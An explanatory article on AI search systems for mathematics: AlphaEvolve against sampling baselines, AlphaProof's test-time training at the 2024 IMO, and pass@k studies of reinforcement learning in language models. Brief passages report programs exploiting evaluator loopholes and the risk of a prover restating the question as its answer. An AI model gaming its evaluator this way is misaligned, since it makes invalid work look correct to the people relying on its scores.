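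The team changed only the prompt, so the hint must have worked by changing the base policy. It may have led the model to abandon approaches that could never reach the target. A researcher working on an open problem can't give this kind of hint as confidently, because nobody yet knows which size is possible.

#### Expertise and loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because writing a first version of a task may take much less time than finding a good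 one.

Some of that effort goes into preventing AlphaEvolve from exploiting the evaluator. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw several such loopholes. Writing an evaluator in code doesn't prevent these exploits under heavy selection if the evaluator measures something slightly different from what the user wants.

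The language models also contributed mathematical knowledge. In a related problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction matched one from a published paper except within a three-dimensional part of the grid. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper. The models may have learned the construction in training or worked it out from similar ones.

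### Nine problems at $20 each

DeepMind had tested AlphaEvolve against weaker versions of itself, but has not released its code. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. They chose nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and allowed each method $20 in model fees per problem.

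The first method, best-of-n, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt every time, runs each program for up to five minutes and keeps the best result. Gideoni and colleagues drew 2,000 programs per problem this way, including some beyond the $20 limit.

The second method, sequential sampling, draws programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, each prompt includes three previous programs and their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, so it doesn't favor good ones. After 10 rounds, it starts over.

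ShinkaEvolve used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family and ran for 500 to 800 generations on each problem. The prompts for all methods gave as little mathematical advice as possible. The table also lists the records from before AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Better | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
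| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
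| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling did so on 6. They matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 2 and 4 problems, respectively. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

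The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is reasonably fair. ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive. But they ran it only once per problem because of the cost. Its results vary between runs: in a separate test with a similar minimal prompt, only one of three runs found its best circle packing. The count of 6 out of 9 could easily change if they repeated the experiment.

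The baselines do less well when compared with AlphaEvolve. Most of their successes are ties, and sequential sampling's clearest improvement, in circle packing, is 0.00004. On all five problems where sequential sampling fell short of AlphaEvolve, it also fell short of the pre-AlphaEvolve record. The choice of problems also favors AlphaEvolve, since it had improved on the earlier record in all nine.

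### Why the kissing number was different

Sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve on four small problems, whose solutions consist of 3, 22, 32 and 78 numbers. Four of the other five allow solutions of any size, such as functions with thousands of steps, and an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions has 6,523 coordinates. A standard optimizer can often find the best values for a few dozen numbers within five minutes, so the language model only has to write a sensible program that calls one. For thousands of numbers, the model has to find a good structure or improve a construction over many runs.

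Gideoni and colleagues had expected the kissing number problem to need such gradual improvement, because language models' first answers often write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one. Both baselines stopped at 438, which is also the kissing number of a long-known 11-dimensional lattice, so the programs may have reproduced that lattice. Using earlier programs as examples did not help sequential sampling get further. Evolution alone was not enough either, since ShinkaEvolve found only 402.

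AlphaEvolve's budget was probably much larger, but results on the first autocorrelation inequality suggest that money isn't the whole explanation. Georgiev and colleagues beat the earlier record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model, while ShinkaEvolve and both baselines failed to beat it with $20.

The most likely reason is that AlphaEvolve's search mode gave each new program the best function found so far. The baselines showed the model earlier programs, but each new program had to build its solution from scratch. If so, the human decision to pass on the function as well as the code mattered more than how the system selected programs for the next prompt. Nobody has tested this directly by adding that feature to plain sampling.

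### A better search space

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of frequencies. Under certain conditions, the two can't both stay nonnegative beyond a point too close to zero. Each example function gives an upper bound on the smallest possible distance from zero, and mathematicians want the lowest such bound.

Earlier researchers built their examples from a family of polynomials and used only the first four terms, which left three numbers to adjust. They reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines. Because all four methods stopped at the same value, it is probably close to the best the formulation allows.

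Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight terms instead of four and rescaling the polynomials. They had to rescale because the leading coefficient of the highest term, in the usual version, grows from 4,096 with four terms to about 268 million with eight, which makes calculations unstable. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, still for $20 each. The change in formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from search in the old one.

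In the old formulation, no valid answer could describe a function with eight terms, so the base policy gave every such function a probability of zero, and no number of samples would have found one. Bits of selection are not a useful measure in such cases, since the logarithm of one over zero is infinite. A person had to decide to allow longer functions.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the reverse by making three other search spaces smaller. When they limited the radius of the circles in the packing problem to 0.1, all three methods reached the same total of 2.514. When they limited the functions in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 10 steps, all three reached 0.3824. With the same limit on the second autocorrelation inequality, the methods came within 0.001 of each other. These spaces were deliberately easy, though. The methods differed more on the unrestricted problems, so the search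 algorithm may still matter when the space is too big for any method to exhaust.

### How advice can be mistaken for a better algorithm

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total, suggestions for placing large and small circles, and the names of suitable optimizers. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, compared with one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to establish that the standard prompt helps, since even if the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to it 20% of the time. But the results are consistent with the more dramatic result for Nikodym sets.

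The same advice made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct the errors their own system tended to make.

Independent sampling did benefit from a different kind of help. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included a function that calculates the best possible radii for any given set of circle centers. With it, 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. Finding the radii is a routine calculation once the centers are fixed, so the function reduced the number of values to search over from 78 to 52. An apparent improvement in a search algorithm's efficiency can therefore come from a few lines that a person added to the prompt.

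### How improbable the results were

Independent sampling gives a direct estimate of the bits of selection, because every program comes from the same base policy. This method matched AlphaEvolve on the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio with no more than 2,000 programs. The best guess is therefore at most 11 bits for each result. If a result needed more than about 15 bits, 2,000 draws would have had less than a 5% chance of finding it. By contrast, FunSearch's I(15,10) result probably needed at least 22 bits relative to its first prompt.

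For the kissing number, the 2,000 failures only make it likely that 593 spheres needed more than about 9 bits. The true figure could be far higher.

The low estimates depend on the model. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, which is newer than the Gemini 2.0 models in AlphaEvolve's original experiments. Gemini 2.5's training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so it could not have memorized them, but it may write better optimization programs than the older models. A result that was improbable for them could therefore be fairly likely for Gemini 2.5.

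They also depend on counting programs rather than the solutions those programs find. A language model would be astronomically unlikely to write down the exact coordinates of a record arrangement of 16 points directly. It is much more likely to write a program that runs a good optimizer from many random starting points, and such a program can find those coordinates in minutes. AlphaGo's search was a fixed procedure outside its policy network, but AlphaEvolve's base policy writes part of the search itself, so an ordinary program can lead to a surprising construction.

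The nine problems did not include matrix multiplication, so AlphaEvolve's best-known result remains untested against these baselines. The closest substitute is DeepMind's test of AlphaEvolve without evolution, which did worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number. That doesn't contradict Gideoni and colleagues, whose plain samples also fell far short on the kissing number.

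### Selection by a noisy evaluator

The mathematical problems can be scored exactly, apart from rounding and loopholes. Gideoni and colleagues also tested the design of scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. They scored each scaffold on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, repeated three times, and then tested the highest-scoring scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

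On the new 2025 problems, the accuracy of every scaffold found by automated search, including those found by plain sampling, dropped by more than 10%. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5%, and did better than the scaffolds on those problems. The 2025 problems may have been harder, but the winning scaffolds also scored lower when the researchers retested them on the 2024 problems with 10 repetitions, because the search had partly selected scaffolds that were lucky the first time.

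Retesting the most promising candidates before choosing among them largely fixed this. With that change, plain sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over 10 answers. Improving the evaluator helped more than replacing plain sampling with ShinkaEvolve, which had shown no clear advantage.

Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in 6 of 10 such competitions. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 optimization tasks when each method could write only 50 programs, a limit that gives evolution little time to build on its early successes.

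### Later systems and training during the search

Some later work suggests that the search algorithm matters more. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and a similar system, OpenEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets, and matched or passed AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9. If these results hold, some design choices in evolutionary systems must matter, but the comparison doesn't include plain sampling.

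Gideoni and colleagues cite later supporting work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems. Those experiments cost hundreds of dollars each, so it is less likely that the baselines do well only because a $20 budget is too small for a complicated system.

ImprovEvolve, the system by Kravatskiy and colleagues, has the language model write three parts instead of a complete search program. One part creates a starting construction, one improves it, and one disturbs it at random. A fixed procedure then alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps any change that helps. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, this produced better programs than asking for a complete one. Kravatskiy and colleagues also found that the model's first programs were varied and already competitive, as Gideoni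 and colleagues would predict. ImprovEvolve's gain came mostly from how people chose to divide the task.

Other systems train the language model during the search. Kravatskiy and colleagues name ThetaEvolve, by Wang and colleagues (2025), and a 2026 method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, both of which use reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve changes the base policy only through the prompt, but these systems also change the model's weights, as AlphaZero's training did, so a program that was improbable at the start can become likely even without examples in the prompt.

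The evidence that training the model during the search helps is still limited. Kravatskiy and colleagues give comparable results for only one problem, the second autocorrelation inequality. ThetaEvolve, which trains its model, reached 0.9469, above AlphaEvolve's first result of 0.8962 but below its later 0.9610. GigaEvo, the evolutionary system on which ImprovEvolve builds, reached 0.9478 without training its model. The systems used different models and budgets, so these figures can't isolate the effect of training.

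## AlphaProof and training on variants of a single problem

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, keeps training its network while it works on a single problem. It generates variations of the problem, learns from the ones it can solve, and returns to the original with an updated policy. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth.

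### Proofs as sequences of moves

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean includes a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. To show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a proof could go like this:

1. The first tactic picks an arbitrary n. The remaining goal is that n² + n is even for this n.
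2. The second splits the goal in two, one for n = 2k and one for n = 2k + 1.
3. In the first case, algebra turns n² + n into 2(2k² + k), which is even.
4. In the second, it turns n² + n into 2(2k² + 3k + 1), also even. No goals remain, and Lean accepts the proof.

Formal proof resembles a one-player game in which the unfinished proof is the position and each tactic is a move. DeepMind combined a language model that proposes tactics with AlphaZero's search and training method. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, confirmed that the search takes place in the formal language, so AlphaProof doesn't first write an ordinary proof and then translate it.

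A Go player needs only one good move each turn, but when step 2 above splits a proof into cases, the prover has to prove all of them. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (Rigby, 2025), notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, the search scores such a split by its hardest case. If one case looks 90% likely to be provable and the other 20%, further work on the first hardly matters. The split therefore works like an opponent's turn in Go, with the opponent always choosing the case that is hardest to prove.

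Lean checks each tactic immediately and rejects illegal ones, but a legal tactic may still lead nowhere, or even replace a true goal with a false one. As in Go, the program therefore needs a learned estimate of which positions are promising.

The number of possible moves is also a problem. AlphaGo could list every legal move, and its exploration bonus would eventually lead it to try each one. Tactics can't be listed in full because they are pieces of text. Jason Rute, a participant in the Lean discussion, said the simplest approach in earlier provers was to have the model generate a fixed number of tactics and search only those. If a program generates ten at a position, a necessary tactic with a prior of 1 in 10,000 will be among them about once in 1,000 tries. When it is missing, searching further below the ten won't add it. The program has to generate more tactics at that position or change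 the network that generates them.

### Training before the contest

Math problems written in Lean are scarce compared with those in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million informal problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the resulting training set contained 80 million formal problems.

AlphaProof could learn even from a mistranslated problem, by proving the resulting statement or, if it was false, disproving it. In the weeks before the contest, AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs of millions of the translated statements. Each verified success trained the network to propose the tactics that had worked, much as AlphaZero learned from the moves its search selected.

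*AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the Lemmata blog that draws on a talk by AlphaProof researcher Thomas Hubert, says the network first trained on Lean's main mathematics library. People wrote that library, so the base policy started with human habits, many of which it later lost. Kim Morrison, a Lean user who read the published proofs, thought their odd syntax looked more like the result of AlphaZero playing against Lean than of Gemini reading human proofs.

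### Training on variants, step by step

The method's name is test-time reinforcement learning, because the training takes place when the system is already facing the problem it has to solve. At the IMO it worked roughly as follows:

1. People translated the problem into Lean by hand.
2. If the problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested many possible answers. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each resulting statement.
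3. For a statement that resisted, the system generated variations of it.
4. AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs of the variations as well as the original.
5. The successes changed the network's weights, and the search continued with the new network until it found a full proof.

The adapted network was for that problem only. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes the change as replacing the 80 million general training problems with just the target and its variants.

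Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, but every attempt at a hard problem may fail. Easier variants of the problem can supply proofs that use some of the same steps. Rute suggested that parts of proofs could help in a similar way, since a failed attempt at the whole problem may still prove a subgoal that comes up again in another attempt.

Suppose a proof needs two unusual tactics, the network gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, and nothing shows that the first was useful until the proof is complete. The network will produce both in about one attempt in a million. If one variant of the problem needs only the first tactic and another needs only the second, the system can expect to solve both variants in about 2,000 attempts. If training on those proofs raises each tactic's probability to 1 in 10, solving the original problem should take about 100 more.

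The proof represents 19.9 bits of selection relative to the network at the start of the day, and 6.6 bits relative to the network that found it. This reduction depends on having variants that are easy enough to solve but still need the unusual steps. The network would learn little from variants it can already prove and nothing from those it can't.

### Results at the 2024 olympiad

Each problem is worth seven points. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together got full marks on four problems, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

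| Problem | Area | Contestants with full marks | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Algebra | Most | Solved by AlphaProof | Up to three days |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | Solved by AlphaProof | Up to three days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Unsolved | – |
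| 6 | Algebra | 5 | Solved by AlphaProof | Up to three days |

The times for AlphaProof are upper limits. Google DeepMind reported only that its systems solved one problem within minutes, presumably the geometry problem, and took up to three days for the others. It didn't give the amount of hardware. The students had two 4.5-hour sessions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, joked that the students too would have solved far more problems in three days.

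People have to state a problem in Lean before AlphaProof can start on it. Problem 5 asks for a strategy that gets a snail across a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, DeepMind's staff took more than a day to state it in Lean, and AlphaProof then made no progress. On problem 3, which concerns a sequence whose terms count earlier terms, the team thought AlphaProof might be close to a partial result worth one point, but an extra day of running didn't produce it.

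The Lean statement of problem 6 already contains the correct answer, 2, which raises another question about credit. Buzzard confirmed in the Lean discussion that the system had found the answers itself. Finding them makes the task harder than the usual test, since the statements in *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, include the answers.

A program that fills in its own answer could simply restate the question. When asked for the set of all numbers with some property, it could answer "the set of all numbers with that property", which Lean would accept as true. Wieser said the team took precautions over what AlphaProof could put in the blank, but he described only one, against answers that would change the type of the equation.

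### Problem 2 and the number ab + 1

Problem 2 is to find the positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n increases. The only answer is a = b = 1, which is easy to guess. The proof depends on thinking of the number ab + 1, which does not appear in the problem.

If m is this number, then ab is one less than m, so ab and −1 have the same remainder after division by m. Neither a nor b shares a factor with m, so the remainders of their powers repeat in cycles, and some length L is a whole number of cycles for both.

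- If n is one less than a multiple of L, then aⁿ has the same remainder as −b. So m divides aⁿ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ + a. The eventual common divisor must therefore be a multiple of m.
- If n is a multiple of L, then aⁿ has remainder 1. Since m must still divide aⁿ + b, it divides 1 + b. But ab + 1 can divide b + 1 only if a = 1, and the same argument gives b = 1.

Everything after the choice of ab + 1 is fairly routine. *AlphaProof and the IMO* says that AlphaProof's proof more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions, except that it works out what would follow if ab + 1 divided the common divisor before proving that it does.

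An easier variant shows how training could lead to this idea. When b = 1, the problem concerns the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. This divisor is a + 1 for odd n and at most 2 for even n, so it can eventually become constant only if a = 1. The useful number, ab + 1, becomes a + 1 in this variant, which is already one of the two numbers given. I don't know whether AlphaProof generated this variant, but proving it would reinforce the right kind of step.

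The Lemmata essay gives some evidence of how improbable ab + 1 was to begin with, using general language models of early 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to solve the problem in about a dozen samples. When the author suggested working with remainders modulo ab + 1, o4-mini-high gave a valid informal proof, while Gemini made little use of the hint. The author wondered how far out in the model's distribution the idea could really have been.

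A dozen failures can't establish how improbable the idea was. Even if all twelve had come from one model, they would show only that its chance of success was probably below 22%, which corresponds to about 2 bits of improbability. The idea could have had a probability of 1 in 20 or 1 in a million. The models tested were also different from AlphaProof's network, so the test is even weaker evidence about the prior that AlphaProof started with.

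Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, noticed that the published proof also begins strangely, with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The base case contains the entire argument, and the induction step is trivial. Few people would write this, but the induction contributes nothing to the argument, so its improbability is not part of the discovery.

### Problem 6

Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the problem that only five contestants solved. A function f takes rational numbers to rational numbers, and for every x and y at least one of these equations holds:

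f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find, with proof, the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function. It is difficult partly because either equation may hold for a given pair, which multiplies the cases to consider.

A human solution starts with standard techniques. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). A few more substitutions show that f never takes the same value twice, so f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) in either equation then gives f(−f(x)) = −x, so f takes every rational value and has an inverse. This means f(r) + f(−r) equals f(r) minus the inverse of f at r, and a harder argument shows that this difference can have at most one value other than 0.

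According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, AlphaProof applied the two equations over and over instead of proving general facts of this kind, and eventually closed every case in the long series that resulted. The essay calls the solution "a complete grind". If that is right, the proof was improbable mostly because it was long, not because any single step was strange, and search suits such a proof because it can keep track of cases that would exhaust a person.

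The proof also needs an example to show that two values are possible. One that works is

f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. For a whole number r, f(r) + f(−r) is 0. For any other r, it is −2, because rounding r and −r down loses a total of 1. It takes a short check of the fractional parts to confirm that one of the two equations always holds.

The best candidate for a surprising step is a construction praised by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped score the solutions. He said in DeepMind's announcement that it was very impressive for the program to find "a non-obvious construction like this". The announcement doesn't specify which construction he meant. He could have been referring to problem 4, where AlphaGeometry 2 added a point to the diagram that made the proof work.

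Neither the announcement nor the Lemmata essay gives the network's probability for the example in problem 6, so the only evidence that the network rated it improbable is that it surprised people. This is weaker evidence than the figure for AlphaGo's move 37, which came from the system's own calculations. Functions that involve rounding are also a common source of odd examples in problems like this one, so a network trained on millions of competition problems may have rated the idea fairly probable.

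### How to divide the credit

The contest tested the whole system once on six problems, which is too little to measure how much each part contributed. The network had already trained for weeks, but the problems still took days of computation, so it did not simply output the proofs. DeepMind also kept training the network during the contest until it had full solutions, and Hubert suggested in his talk that this step was crucial.

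The value of the tree search is more disputed. A participant in the Lean discussion quoted Stanislas Polu, who had tried hard to get good results from tree search in theorem proving. Polu was never convinced that it beat the simpler method of sampling proofs directly, training on the ones that work, and repeating. He asked whether the reference to AlphaZero was "just marketing". Rute disagreed, pointing out that AlphaZero's method is a way of learning as well as searching. He cited results from an earlier prover by Meta in which AlphaZero's method learned much faster than the simpler one.

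The effects of search and of training on variants would be hard to separate even with better data. Every proof the network learned from during the contest came from search, as AlphaZero's training data did, so removing search would also remove the training data. Without the training, search would keep drawing its tactics from the old policy.

Lean's contribution is easier to see, because it can identify a single valid proof among any number of failed attempts. Lemmata points out that without Lean, someone who sampled a language model a thousand times would have had no good way to tell whether the outputs were "99.9% junk or 100% junk".

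### Provers since 2024

A year later, DeepMind got a better result without Lean. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model built for longer reasoning, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, working entirely in ordinary language. It scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, and the IMO's graders found most of its solutions easy to follow.

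*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems but kept the formal checker. The system proposes intermediate results informally, translates them into Lean, and completes the formal proof by search. An informal plan can supply a step that a tactic-by-tactic search would rarely try, and Lean still rejects the plan if the details fail.

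*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system that reached the gold threshold in 2026 with 30 points. The system uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them with extra training for olympiad proofs. The models write complete proofs in ordinary language, then repeatedly check them for errors and revise them. A separate stage, which also uses a lot of computing, selects the version to submit. The system uses no formal prover or outside tools.

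Nemotron's result shows that a system with a strong policy still needs search, since Nemotron generates and compares many candidate proofs. Its amount of search is hard to compare with AlphaProof's because AlphaProof searches through single tactics and Nemotron searches through whole proofs. Nemotron also uses models to evaluate proofs, and they can accept a proof with a subtle gap that Lean, AlphaProof's evaluator, would reject.

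<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: S4 is the supplement to the Nature article that the research tool barred. The bar appears to cover it too, so this section does not use it. The benchmark scores by search budget, and the numerical split between network, search and test-time training, are therefore missing. -->

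## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning in language models

Anyone can ask an open language model the same question thousands of times and count the correct answers, whereas nobody outside DeepMind can measure how improbable AlphaGo's or AlphaProof's best results were under their base policies. Researchers have used counts from language models to argue about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only raises the probability of answers it could already produce.

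### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k = 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has the same success rate if its evaluator never makes mistakes.

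A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two very different models can have the same score. For example, two models could each have a pass@1 of 1% on a set of 100 problems. If the first always solves the same problem and never solves the others, its pass@100 is still 1%. If the second has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@100 is about 63%.

### How coverage grows with more samples

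In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

| Model | Task | One sample | Many samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
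| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% of the software problems in one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

Coverage often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where c is the coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Coverage grows much more slowly than the formula for a single problem predicts, because problems differ greatly in difficulty. If each sample from Pythia-160M had a 0.27% chance of solving any given MATH problem, 1,000 samples would solve about 93% of the problems, but 10,000 samples actually left 43% unsolved.

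More samples help only if some method can identify a correct one. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing one answer per problem with a majority vote, a learned reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same increase in samples, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples has no effect on a majority vote, and the reward model could not reliably identify it.

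Automatic checkers avoid most of this problem but have other faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. If every answer fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Unlike AlphaZero, standard RLVR has no tree search to improve on the policy's choices, so it can reinforce only answers the model samples.

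Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

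Longer training widened the gap. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 problems that were not part of its training:

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find existing solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

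The paper's own data contain some exceptions. Six versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with a different RLVR algorithm, were all slightly ahead of the base model on the MATH500 benchmark at 256 samples. In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed, though it failed four that the base model solved.

A KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the trained model near its base, did not preserve coverage. Pass@1 was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it. The usual penalty weights each output by its probability under the trained model, so losing a rare answer barely changes it. Removing a correct answer with a base probability of 0.001 adds only about 0.001 nats. This explains why the penalty does so little to preserve rare answers, but not why coverage was worse with it than without it.

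### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance on each try and would answer 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@k on such a benchmark may still include wrong reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very hard.

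*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by an RLVR method called DAPO, and reports that the base model often reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning. This weakens the case that the base model could already solve everything the trained one can. But the measure relies on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning, and that model can make mistakes.

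The two findings are compatible. The base model seems able to reach some very hard answers by reasoning, but pass@k on numerical problems overstates how many.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RLVR mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favors, another method should be able to do so without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

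Lowering a model's temperature is different because it sharpens the probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) separately. In an example adapted from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model starts with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. The plan leads to a single response, while the guess leads to either of two, each with a total probability of 30%.

- Low temperature compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ at the first step, so it chooses the plan only 16% of the time.
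- The power distribution compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it chooses the plan 61% of the time.

Calculating the power distribution exactly would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible. Karan and Du approximate it by picking a random point in a draft and regenerating everything after it. They decide whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the two versions are under the base model, corrected for how likely the procedure was to propose each. They extend the draft in blocks and repeat the regeneration step ten times per block, which takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of this extra computation to regenerating from points where the next token was nearly certain, and propose concentrating on the uncertain points.

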